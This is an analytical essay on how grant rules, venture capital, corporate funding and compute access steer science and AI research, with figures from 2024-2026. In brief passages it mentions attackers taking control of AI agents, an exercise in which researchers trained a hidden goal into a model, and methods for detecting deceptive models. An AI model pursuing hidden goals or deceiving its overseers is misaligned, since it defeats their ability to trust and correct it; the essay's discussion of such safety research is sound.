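The NIH now pays for more projects in full at the start, which is one reason it funds fewer new ones. Suppose an institute has $10 million for new grants that each cost $500,000 a year for five years. It can start 20 if it pays year by year, but only four if it pays the full $2.5 million for each at once. Later budgets would have fewer old grants to pay for, so the number of new ones should recover, but that doesn't help people who apply during the change. AAMC estimates that grants paid in full at the start rose from 10% of competitive research project grants in 2024 to 22% in 2026. More than half of those in 2026 were small two-year grants for exploratory work.

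With fewer new grants, pay lines at institutes such as the National Cancer Institute fell to the 4th percentile, according to R&D World's *What the NIH’s new funding model means for your lab*. A strict cutoff is hard on proposals that divide reviewers. Suppose a proposal needs an average score of 1.5 or lower. If 17 of the 20 reviewers give it a perfect 1 and three give it a 6, it averages 1.75 and fails, while a proposal that gets ten 1s and ten 2s averages 1.5 and succeeds.

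In January 2026 the NIH stopped using pay lines, the score cutoffs for funding grants. Institute directors still see the reviewers' opinions, but they also weigh the institute's priorities, the applicant's career stage and the geographic spread of funding. The NIH argues that this will reward risk-taking and help young scientists. It could, because a director who reads the critiques can fund a divisive proposal whose average score would have missed the cutoff. NIH directors say many institutes already worked this way (NIH, 2026).

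In August 2026 the NIH proposed to go further and hide the final scores, even from its own staff. Applicants would learn only whether they were in the top quarter, the second quarter or the bottom half. In *My Response to Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes from NIH Peer Review*, Marcum (2026) objects that scientists in the second quarter would not know whether they had narrowly missed a grant or needed to start again. The change would also make it harder for economists to compare near misses with narrow winners.

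More discretion helps new ideas only if the people who use it are looking for good science. The NIH now runs proposals through software that searches for terms such as "racism", "gender" and "vaccination refusal", according to HealthDay's *Drop in NIH Funding Delays Thousands of Studies* (2026). Some scientists have had to rework flagged proposals before getting their money. Jennifer Troyer, a former NIH official, told WXXI News that awards she had signed were stopped because the health department, the White House or its budget office had found them unacceptable.

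These checks add another approval step, which makes the system more of a hierarchy in Sah and Stiglitz's sense. The NIH spent its full grants budget in both years, so the money that rejected proposals would have received went to other research. The total budget stayed about the same, so the harm to those ideas came from filtering and steering.

In May 2026 the White House budget office proposed to make such checks standard across the government. Senior political appointees would have to approve every discretionary grant, and scientific reviewers would only advise, according to Mondaq's *A New Rulebook for Federal Grantmaking* (2026). Agencies could also end a grant that no longer matched their priorities, which would make long projects that span a change of government risky. Congress has blocked the rule until 11 December 2026, according to *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed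 OMB Grants Rule*, an appeal from AIBS, a biologists' association that opposes the rule. The National Science Foundation has dropped the parts of its draft policy that rested solely on the proposal, but other agencies are still adding parts of the proposal to their policies.

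## How venture capital selects technologies

Scientists who fail to win a grant can sometimes start a company and look for investors instead. Venture capital has a reputation for backing ideas that grant committees would reject. *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation* (Lerner and Nanda, 2020) reports that fewer than 0.5% of American companies receive it, but that companies that had received it made up 47% of the young non-financial companies that went public between 1995 and 2018. Some of them would have succeeded with any investor. But the investors' involvement seems to help, since companies did better when a new airline route made it easier for their venture capitalists to visit.

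### Why a fund needs a few very large wins

Most of the money in a venture fund comes from outside investors such as pension funds and university endowments. The fund's managers typically have about five years to choose companies and the rest of a ten-year term to sell their stakes. They usually charge around 2% of the fund a year and keep about 20% of any profit.

Suppose investors put $100 million into a fund and fees take $20 million over ten years. The managers invest the other $80 million in 20 companies, at $4 million each. Ten companies return nothing, eight return $45 million between them, and the last two return $255 million, for a total of $300 million. The managers take a fifth of the $200 million profit, which leaves the investors with $260 million. Without the two big winners, the investors would have lost more than half their money. These proportions match studies cited in *Investment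 cycles and startup innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013), in which about half of venture-backed companies returned nothing and 10% of investments produced 85% of the returns.

A fund like this has to refuse many sound ideas. An investment with an even chance of turning $4 million into $12 million is profitable on average, but 20 of them would turn $80 million into only $120 million, a poor result for investors who put in $100 million ten years earlier. An idea with a small market can therefore fail to attract venture capital even if everyone agrees it will probably work.

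Missing a big winner also costs much more than backing a failure. The venture firm Sequoia put $12.5 million into Google in 1999, and its stake was worth $4 billion when it sold in 2005. A partner at Bessemer, another leading firm, had declined to meet Google's founders. Bessemer also turned down Apple, Intel and eBay. All four companies found other investors.

### What a cheap test is worth

Venture capitalists limit their losses through staged financing, in which they invest in rounds and stop when the results are bad. This makes some ideas worth backing even when they are very unlikely to succeed.

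Suppose two technologies each have a 5% chance of working. Each would cost $201 million to develop and would be worth $2 billion if it worked. An investor who paid the full cost of either one at the start would, on average, get back $100 million and so lose $101 million.

An investor can test the first technology for $1 million. One project in ten passes, including every project that would eventually work, so a project that passes has a 50% chance of success. Spending the remaining $200 million on a project that passes produces $1 billion of value on average. Nine times in ten, the project fails the test and the investor stops, losing $1 million. The average profit is 10% × ($1 billion − $200 million) − $1 million, or $79 million.

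With the second technology, the investor learns nothing until $200 million has been spent, perhaps because finding out what the product will cost requires building a full-size factory. The investor rejects it, although its odds, total cost and possible reward are the same as the first's. It would be worth backing only if success were worth more than $4 billion.

Even if the test wrongly failed half of the projects that would have worked, the investor would still make $34 million on average. So a venture firm can have excellent returns and still discard half of the good ideas it tests.

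Technologies that take a long time to develop are also less attractive to investors. To an investor who wants 20% a year, $2 billion in five years is worth about $800 million today, but $2 billion in fifteen years is worth only $130 million. A ten-year fund would also have to sell its stake long before the fifteen years were up. Lerner and Nanda suggest that funds rarely last longer because their investors fear paying fees to a poor manager for decades.

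These rules favour software, which companies can usually build from proven technology and test quickly with customers. A new battery material is harder to judge because, even if it works in the laboratory, nobody knows how many people will buy it until someone finds out what it costs to make in bulk. Drugs are also slow and expensive to develop, but investors can estimate the sales of a drug that passes its trials, and they can stop funding it after each trial. A public grant can sometimes pay for the first test, as the Department of Energy's small awards did.

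### The market before the AI boom

In 2020, before the surge in AI investment, Lerner and Nanda worried that venture capital had become too narrow. They found that ten classes of technology accounted for 48% of patents filed by venture-backed companies between 2008 and 2017, compared with 24% for the top ten classes among other companies' patents.

Charles River Ventures is an example of how the market changed. Its first fund, raised in 1970, put nearly $6 million into 18 companies, including makers of an electric car, strong fabric for balloons, equipment for pig farms and birth control for dogs. By the end of 2019, about 90% of the firm's investments were in information technology. Across the industry, hardware received 42% of venture money in the late 1980s and then lost much of its share to software and services.

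Investors had a good reason to shift toward software. Between 1991 and 2019, software investments returned 24% a year before fees, compared with 17% for hardware, 13% for healthcare and 2% for clean technology, which includes renewable energy. At those rates, $100 would become about $860 after ten years in software and $122 in clean technology, and a fund's fees would take most or all of the $22 gain.

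The low return shows that clean technology was a poor fit for venture funds, but the technology may still have been valuable. An investor's return doesn't include the benefit of cleaner air to everyone else. Solar panels eventually became one of the cheapest sources of electricity, largely because of big manufacturers and government subsidies. The returns also don't show how many other energy ideas venture capitalists refused, or how many of those would have worked.

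Lerner and Nanda also worried about how few investors controlled the money. They counted 985 venture firms that backed at least one American start-up in 2018. Together these firms had raised about $284 billion since 2014, and the top 50 had raised half of it.

Fifty funders is still far more than American AI researchers could turn to when ARPA dominated their field. If 50 firms judged independently and each had only a 5% chance of backing a good idea, at least one would back it 92% of the time. But venture firms are unlikely to be that independent. Among the partners at the largest firms who sat on company boards, 91% were men, and three quarters had attended an Ivy League university, Caltech, MIT or Stanford. More than 90% of these firms' partners worked around San Francisco, New York or Boston. People with such similar backgrounds may well overlook the same good ideas, though these figures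 don't measure how often they did.

The large firms also influence what the small ones fund. A small firm can often afford only a start-up's first round, and needs a larger investor to pay for the later ones. Before backing a new kind of battery, it has to consider whether a large firm will want to invest in batteries two years later. If it expects the large firms to refuse, it is right to refuse too, even if it thinks the battery will work. Hundreds of small firms may therefore add less variety than you would expect from their number.

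### When the next round does not come

Sometimes a company with good prospects cannot raise its next round, a danger investors call financing risk. *Financing Risk and Innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2017) analyses this risk using a model in which there is always enough money for every worthwhile project. A company in the model can still fail if each investor expects the others to stop investing, because it then makes sense for each of them to stop.

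Financing risk is worst for the most unusual projects. Suppose two projects each need $20 million now and another $60 million if the first round goes well. The riskier project has a 25% chance of reaching the second round and would be worth $200 million when finished. The safer project has a 75% chance and would be worth $120 million.

| Average profit | Long shot | Safer project |
|---|---|---|
| The second round is certain to come | $15 million | $25 million |
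| The second round comes half the time | −$2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| The investor pays for both rounds at the start | −$30 million | $10 million |

When the second round becomes doubtful, the riskier project is no longer worth starting. Investors could remove the doubt by providing all the money at the start, but they would lose the chance to stop after a bad result. That loss matters less for the safer project because it usually succeeds. So when investors are nervous about later funding, money shifts towards safer projects, even if nobody has changed their mind about the technologies.

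Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue that investors back stranger companies when money is plentiful. In a 2013 paper, they tested this on 12,285 American start-ups that received their first funding between 1985 and 2004. Start-ups funded in busy periods were more likely to go bankrupt, but those that succeeded had higher valuations when they were sold or went public. They also filed more patents, which other inventors cited more often. If investors had only become careless, we would expect more failures without the larger successes. The pattern was particularly strong among the most experienced investors, so it did not come only from newcomers following a trend.

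A new technology can also attract money and produce extreme results without the money causing those results. To address this, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf looked at how much money had flowed into buyout funds one to two years before the start-ups were funded. Buyout funds buy established companies, but pension funds often set one budget for both buyouts and venture capital. A rise in that budget gives venture capitalists more to spend for reasons that have little to do with new inventions. Start-ups funded after such rises showed the same pattern of more failures and larger successes. The test could be misleading if the rises also predicted how much risk investors wanted to take, but it is good evidence that unusual ideas get funded when money is plentiful.

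Companies that start in a boom still have to survive its end. Shares in American companies that last raised money in 2021, the peak of the previous boom, traded at a 59.1% discount in 2026, according to *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half* (Dina, 2026).

### Does AI starve other technologies?

Start-ups around the world raised $698.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, according to CB Insights figures in Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026). AI companies raised $495.5 billion of this, or 71%. OpenAI ($132 billion) and Anthropic ($95 billion) together raised about a third of the total. In the United States, AI's share was 82.7%, according to the industry's trade body, the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2026).

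A rising share for AI does not by itself mean less money for everything else. The data company Crunchbase found that AI took 64% of the world's venture funding in the third quarter of 2026, 14 percentage points more than a year earlier, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). Total funding grew from $104 billion to $159 billion over the same year, according to National Law Review's *Q3 2026* (2026). Combining these figures gives a rough estimate of what was left for other companies:

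| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | $52 billion | $102 billion |
| All other companies | $52 billion | $57 billion |

Other companies received slightly more money. The CB Insights figures also show funding outside AI rising, from roughly $170 billion to $200 billion over the first nine months of the year.

Without the AI boom, other companies might have received even more, but much of the AI money probably would not have gone to them. American start-ups raised $515.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, while American venture funds raised only $108.5 billion from their investors. Funds can also invest money they raised earlier, but a large part of the difference must have come from corporations, sovereign wealth funds and other investors that don't normally back small start-ups.

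The decline in the number of companies that get money is more worrying. The CB Insights figures imply that deals outside AI fell by about 16%, although AI deals fell by 21%. Databases often add small deals late, so the true declines may be smaller. AI is unlikely to be the only cause. According to PitchBook's *2026 US Venture Capital Outlook*, the number of American companies receiving their first venture investment had already fallen from a peak of 5,722 in 2021 to 4,674 in 2023. It was 4,154 in 2025, still slightly above the 2015 figure.

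Within the totals, funding also differs greatly between fields. Aerospace, robotics, chips and energy were each fields in which companies raised at least $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Some of these fields benefit directly from AI's demand for processors and electricity. Investors are choosier about start-ups outside the favoured fields, according to newmoney's *KPMG* (2026), an article on a report by the accounting firm KPMG.

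AI can also bring money into an older field without helping most of the companies in it. Health was the best-funded European technology sector in November 2026, with €4.8 billion, according to Tech.eu's *European tech funding nearly doubles to €11.9B in November* (2026). About €4.5 billion of that went to Isomorphic Labs, a British company that uses AI to discover drugs, which left about €0.3 billion for all the other European health start-ups.

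Control of venture capital also seems to have become more concentrated since Lerner and Nanda wrote. Five venture firms raised 73.1% of the new money committed to American funds in the first quarter of 2026, according to PitchBook (2026). That share can vary widely with which firms happen to finish raising a fund. Over the first nine months, though, funds of at least $500 million raised 78.1% of the money while making up only 6% of funds. Firms raising their first fund got about 4.5%. A start-up whose idea the large firms dislike therefore has fewer well-funded alternatives.

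### Rival approaches to AI

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's work suggests that in a boom this large, investors should also fund some unusual ideas within AI. Most leading AI systems are built on language models, which first learn by predicting text. Several well-known researchers think other methods will go further, and they have raised very large sums to try them.

Yann LeCun, who belonged to the Canadian programme that supported neural networks in the 2000s, left Meta to found Advanced Machine Intelligence. He argues that predicting text will not lead to human-level intelligence, and wants systems to learn from video and other sensor data how the physical world behaves. His company raised $1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to KPMG's *Venture Pulse* (2026). David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence in London and sought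 about $1 billion early in 2026. He wants systems to learn mainly by trial and error instead of from human writing.

Ilya Sutskever, one of the students behind the 2012 ImageNet result and later a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The company planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe system more capable than people. It raised $5 billion in one of the two largest rounds of the third quarter of 2026.

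Investors put large sums into companies that have no product yet because an expensive, untested technology is worth backing if the possible reward is large enough. They have seen how much a successful AI company can be worth. Anthropic raised $65 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and became the most valuable private company on Crunchbase's list, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Investors in an unusual laboratory can also hope that others will fund its next round while the boom lasts.

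These sums are small next to what the leaders raised. LeCun's $1 billion is less than half a percent of the $227 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic raised in nine months. But it is still a very large amount for an unproven approach, and would have funded the Canadian programme for more than a thousand years.

Most of the other large rounds did not go to rival approaches. Mistral in France and Moonshot in China, which each raised $3.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, both build language models. They give customers more choice and add some technical variety, but any basic limitation of language models would probably affect them too.

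The founders of the unusual laboratories were also already famous. LeCun has won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Silver and Sutskever had led or contributed to some of the field's best-known results. Lerner and Nanda note that early investors rely heavily on signs of founders' quality, and that nobody knows whether this is a good way to choose. The new laboratories are strong evidence that venture capitalists will fund an eminent researcher's unorthodox idea, but we can infer very little from them about whether an unknown researcher with the same idea could raise even $1 million.

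### What venture capital buys in AI safety

In AI safety, most venture money goes to companies that sell security, testing or monitoring. In the third quarter of 2026, more than a third of seed deals for American cybersecurity companies, usually their first venture funding, went to AI security (Help Net Security, *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals*, 2026). Most of these companies are trying to secure AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user. An agent that can read a company's email and make payments can do expensive damage if an attacker takes control of it, so businesses will pay to prevent that.

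Investors can also see how they might sell such companies. In July 2026, the security firm Cyera announced it would buy Oasis Security, which protects AI agents, in a deal valued at $1 billion. Established companies also continue to raise money. Sentra, an Israeli company in AI data security, raised $150 million in November 2026, according to Globes' *Israeli startups raised over $900m in November* (2026).

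Some venture-backed companies do work that is closer to safety research. Irregular, which tests whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks and how well they resist them, raised $80 million in 2025. Goodfire raised $50 million the same year to develop interpretability tools. So venture capital can pay for fairly basic research if investors think it will lead to a product.

Security work overlaps with safety research, since a tool that limits what an agent can do may protect against both attackers and the agent itself. But customers pay mainly to avoid their own losses. They have much less reason to pay for research on harms that would fall on everyone, or for discoveries their competitors could use for free.

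The need for a second round pushes safety companies further towards products. A few years ago, a start-up typically needed about $1 million in yearly subscription revenue to raise its Series A, the round after seed. It now needs closer to $3 million, according to figures from the investment firm DataTribe reported by Help Net Security. A company that monitors AI agents for banks might reach that target within two years. Researchers in agent foundations have no obvious customers, so they would probably have to change their subject to raise venture capital.

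## How company money and computing power steer AI research

A researcher who can't find investors for an idea about AI may still be able to test it, but the price depends heavily on compute, the processing power used to train, run and study AI models. A few firms control most of it. Nvidia's chips provide more than 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, according to Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). High compute prices can affect which ideas survive even if these firms never refuse a proposal, and some kinds of idea cost far more to test than others.

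### The hardware lottery

Suppose two ways of training a model are equally good. Nobody knows the right settings in advance, so each experiment has a 5% chance of working. The first method suits existing chips and costs $1,000 a try. The second runs fifty times slower on them and costs $50,000 a try. A researcher with $50,000 can test the first method fifty times and has a 92% chance of getting it to work (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). The same money pays for one test of the second method, which has a 5% chance of working. Other researchers will probably see one success and one failure, and conclude that the first method is better.

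*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes many cases like this, in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks were at a disadvantage for decades because they need huge numbers of simple multiplications, which graphics cards do many at a time and ordinary processors do slowly. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics cards.

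Neural networks now have the advantage, because chip designers build for them. Hooker cites capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to help image recognition cope with rotated objects. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors, but very badly on graphics cards and Google's AI chips. A new chip typically cost $30–80 million and took two to three years to develop, and it made commercial sense only if it would stay in use for more than three years. So a method usually has to make money before anyone builds a chip for it, which is hard if it runs badly on existing chips.

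Nobody knows whether capsule networks would have justified the cost of designing a chip for them, and Hooker concedes that such questions are hard to answer. Some approaches that existing chips were thought to disadvantage have also done better than expected. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that chips designed for today's language models could hold back text diffusion, in which a model drafts a whole passage and then refines it instead of writing one word after another. But Google showed an experimental text-diffusion model that same year, and the start-up Inception began selling one that runs on Nvidia's chips.

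Researchers can also influence the hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms for new kinds of chips before the chips are widely available, which gives manufacturers a reason to make them. This should work best for methods close to the mainstream, such as neural networks that skip most of their calculations. It should help less with an idea that needs a machine made from new materials, which Hooker expects to take ten to twenty years to develop.

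### Who can run the experiments

In a 2023 article in *Science*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured companies' growing share of computing power, data and skilled researchers. MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* summarises the article. Companies made 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. In image recognition, company models were on average 29 times the size of academic ones. Papers with at least one company author rose from 22% of those at leading AI conferences in 2000 to 38% in 2020.

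Companies still build nearly all the leading models. Stanford HAI lists 95 notable models from 2025. Companies alone made 87 of them, and universities alone made one. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together made 42. The list favours models that set records or attract many citations, so it is weak evidence of who runs small experiments. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) found that companies' lead was especially large in language and image generation, and noted that much academic research doesn't need large amounts of compute.

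Universities still produce most AI publications, with 68% of the total in 2024 compared with 11.5% from companies. Companies working alone wrote 19 of the 100 most-cited papers of 2022 but only six of the top 100 of 2024. Secrecy may explain some of that fall. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. Chesterman and Loy (2026) argue in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that universities find it increasingly hard to examine or reproduce the systems that science relies on.

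Companies' pull on new researchers seems to have weakened a little. About 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities joined companies in 2004, and 77% did in 2022. By 2024 the share had fallen to 63%, according to Wally Boston's *AI in Academia*. The number of new PhDs rose by 22% from 2022 to 2024, so companies hired about as many as before and universities hired the additional graduates.

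The most direct evidence of steering comes from interviews. In beSpacific's *Risk of 'Industrial Capture' Looms Over AI Revolution*, Ahmed said that many of the researchers the team interviewed had abandoned lines of work because they lacked the compute or engineers to compete with companies. The interviews don't show how many of these projects were promising, and some of the ideas may have survived because companies were already working on them.

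### Did the range of topics shrink?

If compute steers researchers towards the same methods, the topics of their papers should become less varied. One way to measure variety is to square each topic's share of the papers and add up the results. With ten equally popular topics, the sum is 10 × 0.1², or 0.1. If one topic grows to 55% and the other nine shrink to 5% each, the sum rises to 0.325. Dividing 1 by the sum gives the number of equally popular topics that would give the same sum. In this example, that number falls from ten to about three.

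*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) applied this measure and two others, which also account for how different the topics are from each other, to AI papers posted online up to August 2020. By two of the three measures, variety rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017. The third also levelled off, but at a different time. The evidence up to 2020 therefore mostly shows that variety stopped growing while the number of papers was rising very fast.

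In samples of equal size, research involving companies was less varied than other research. Companies wrote more about advertising, recommendation systems and graphics cards, while academics wrote more about medicine, law and ethics. But research from MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon was among the least varied, along with research from Google and Microsoft. Those universities work closely with companies, which may explain this. They may also choose the same topics as companies because researchers expect the next important results there.

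More recent studies suggest that computer science has continued to converge. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) tracked topics at five publication venues from 2017 to 2025. At one venue that specialises in language processing, papers on large language models rose from almost none to about 445 a year. Older subjects, such as correcting grammar, attracted about as many papers as before, so their share fell sharply. New subtopics also appeared within work on language models, so the field gained some variety even as it concentrated on those models.

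*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found that computer science papers had been growing more alike since long before 2022, and that the trend had slowed slightly since 2021. Such measures can easily mislead. In the same study, papers in medicine and biology seemed to converge sharply after 2022, but most of the change disappeared when the analysis left out 105 stock phrases, such as standard publishing notices.

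None of these studies can separate the effect of compute on researchers' choices from the effect of language models' success. Researchers would have moved to language models in large numbers even if compute were free, because the models work. It is harder to judge whether enough people kept working on the alternatives, since we can't learn how many would be enough by counting topics.

### Papers that thank a company

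Klinger and colleagues, cited in *Who is leading in AI?* (2023), found that AI papers with company authors receive about twice as many citations as others. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) used acknowledgements to identify who funded about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. The share with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

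| Funding named in the paper | Papers | Median citations | Average age of the work cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 4.79 years |
| Public or non-profit only | 25,190 | 44 | 4.92 years |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 5.03 years |

Company-funded papers clearly received more citations, but the study's headline figures exaggerate the gap. Gnewuch and Ruas report that 12% of company-funded papers had a high impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. They calculated these figures by dividing each group's h-index (the largest number *h* such that *h* papers have at least *h* citations each) by its number of papers, which favours small groups. Suppose one paper in ten gets at least 100 citations and one in twenty gets at least 200. A group of 1,000 such papers has an h-index of 100, or 10% of its papers, while a group of 4,000 papers of the same quality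 has an h-index of 200, or only 5%.

The other two findings are weaker. Company-funded papers cited each other about two percentage points more than the average paper cited them, which the study describes as insularity, but this gap was even larger for the other two groups. Company-funded papers also cited newer work than papers with no funding did, but only by about three months.

Citations can't show whether company money improved a paper, brought it attention or went to researchers who were already well known. Companies also publish tools, such as Meta's PyTorch software, that thousands of people cite because they use them. The study reports a correlation of 0.133 between funding and citations and concludes that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation, but the correct figure is the square of the correlation, under 2%.

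The data also leave out NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, and everything after 2022. Many papers by company employees probably count as unfunded, because employees rarely list their employer as a funder. The study provides good evidence that company-funded work is prominent but weak evidence that it is insular.

### What company safety teams publish

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 by topic (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*). The largest groups were about interpretability and about improving human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training. Better feedback also makes a chatbot more useful to customers, so a company has two reasons to pay for this research.

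The three companies had published little or nothing on how groups of AI systems might fail together, or on designing systems to be safe from the start. They had also done little work on "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the problem. The institute did not expect companies to become much more interested in any of these subjects, but it was too pessimistic about model organisms. In 2025, for example, Anthropic published an exercise in which teams tried to discover a hidden goal that colleagues had trained into a model.

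*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss et al., 2025) compared 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five companies and six American universities. The companies' research focused increasingly on training models to behave well and testing them before release, and less on problems that appear once people are using a model, such as bias. The study found particularly large gaps in research on medicine, finance, misinformation and addictive features.

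The companies may have good reasons for this emphasis, since a fault is cheaper to fix before release. They may also study harms in use without publishing the results, because publication could damage sales or help someone who sues them. They do occasionally publish such work, as in March 2025, when OpenAI and MIT released research on emotional reliance on ChatGPT. But outsiders rarely have records of how people use a model, so few of them can study these harms when a company neglects them. By contrast, a university that wants to test a model before release can at least run similar tests on one it can download.

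### Sponsorship bias

Company money can also influence what researchers conclude. The best evidence comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a Cochrane review of medical research, compared drug and medical device studies funded by the manufacturer with studies that had other sponsors. The manufacturer-funded studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. For example, if half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of the manufacturer-funded studies would.

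The manufacturers' studies did no worse on standard checks, such as whether patients were properly randomised. Some of the gap may arise because companies test products they already expect to work. But a company can also compare its drug with a weak rival, measure the outcome most likely to favour the drug, or leave a disappointing result unpublished. An AI company has similar choices when it reports that a new model is safer than the last one, and it usually faces less outside scrutiny than a drug company seeking approval.

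*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) makes a harsher comparison between technology companies and the tobacco industry. From the 1950s, American cigarette companies paid for academic research through a body they had created, which helped them present the link between smoking and cancer as unsettled. The paper argues that technology companies' grants similarly improve their image, influence which questions scientists ask and help them find sympathetic academics. Gnewuch and Ruas cite a finding that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social implications in top journals had at least one author with financial ties to large technology companies.

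In at least one well-known case, a company tried to stop criticism. Google opposed the publication of a paper on the risks of large language models, and two of its leading ethics researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, lost their jobs in the dispute that followed. Klinger and colleagues say both were dismissed, although Google said Gebru had resigned. The paper came out in 2021 and became one of the best-known criticisms of language models. Other employees may have learned to avoid the subject, but nobody could count how many did.

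In other ways, the tobacco comparison fits AI badly. Cigarette companies disputed strong evidence that their products were already killing people, whereas many of the harms AI safety researchers worry about have not happened. AI companies also publish embarrassing results about their own models, and several of their leaders have warned that the technology could be catastrophic. Scientists could count cancer deaths without a cigarette company's help, but they often need a developer's permission to study an unreleased model. Drug companies are a closer match because they too sell useful products and hold much of the evidence about them.

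The companies have a strong case for doing much of this research themselves. Their staff can look inside the newest models, use thousands of chips and put a good idea into a product within months. They have an incentive to make their models safe, because customers will leave a company whose model misleads them or deletes their files. That incentive is weaker when the harm falls on people who are not customers, or when the safe choice is to delay a release while a rival goes ahead. We therefore expect company laboratories to be good at finding faults in their products but less keen to ask whether they should release them.

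### Cheap tests of neglected ideas

AI may weaken the link between money and ideas by making ideas much cheaper to test. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematics problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The company then posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, about 9% of the total. A mathematician spending one month on each problem would have needed 333 years to try them all. No funding panel would have paid for that, so it would have had to guess which problems were worth trying.

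When testing an idea costs almost nothing, funders can test it instead of guessing whether it will work. This could matter most for ideas that look unpromising, since nobody has to defend spending money on them. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, but about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

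Most safety research can't be checked so easily. If a model generates a new method for detecting deception in other models, somebody still has to build the detector, train deceptive models and test the detector on them. That takes compute, and the result may not apply to the next generation of models. People had also already written down the 4,000 problems, whereas a neglected safety idea may be too vague for a model to work on. Work in agent foundations that ends in a theorem could benefit sooner, though a computer can check only the proof, not whether the theorem addresses the right problem.

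The most capable model was also available only inside OpenAI, so the company decided which problems the model was used on. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, raises the same concern about the Genesis Mission, a US government programme to build AI systems for science across 17 national laboratories. The programme covers energy, materials, biology and defence, but not climate science. Jeannot argues that research outside its agenda will become slower, less visible and harder to fund, even if nobody forbids it.

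The evidence so far on whether AI broadens science is mixed. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, predicts the shapes of proteins, including many that nobody had worked out in a laboratory. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) found that after AlphaFold, basic research on proteins whose shapes had been unknown rose by 15–40% relative to research on proteins whose shapes were already known. They have not yet found a similar shift in early drug development.

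Hao, Xu and colleagues found a less encouraging result in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, which analyzed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who did not, but AI use was associated with a 4.63% narrower range of topics, according to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*. The papers date from 1980 to 2025, so many of them involved much older tools than today's models. One likely reason for the difference is that AlphaFold gave scientists information about proteins they had known little about, whereas many AI tools work best on subjects that already have plenty of data.

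Progress in algorithms could also help researchers with little compute. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms contributed more than extra compute to recent gains in model capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than outsiders usually estimated. If companies publish their improvements, or others rediscover them, a university can do more with the same chips.

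Even 10²⁶ operations would take a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second about 69 million hours, which would cost roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. Finding the better algorithms also takes many failed experiments. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company with more chips can test more ideas for saving compute, so progress that makes experiments cheaper for everyone may also keep the largest laboratories ahead.

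### Public and donated compute

Governments can buy compute and share it among researchers. Canada has done this for years, but Ahmed and colleagues reported that its national platform could meet only about 20% of academics' demand for graphics cards. The United States began piloting a national AI research resource in 2024, partly with equipment and credits from companies. In October 2026, Nvidia committed compute to AI safety research in the United Kingdom.

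Donated compute relieves a shortage, and the donor need not have a say over individual projects if an independent body allocates it. It does less to counter the hardware lottery, because a gift of Nvidia's chips is most useful to researchers whose methods already run well on them, and more people learn to use Nvidia's products as a result. This doesn't hurt a safety researcher who wants to study an existing language model, but someone with a very different design for an AI system might benefit more from cash.

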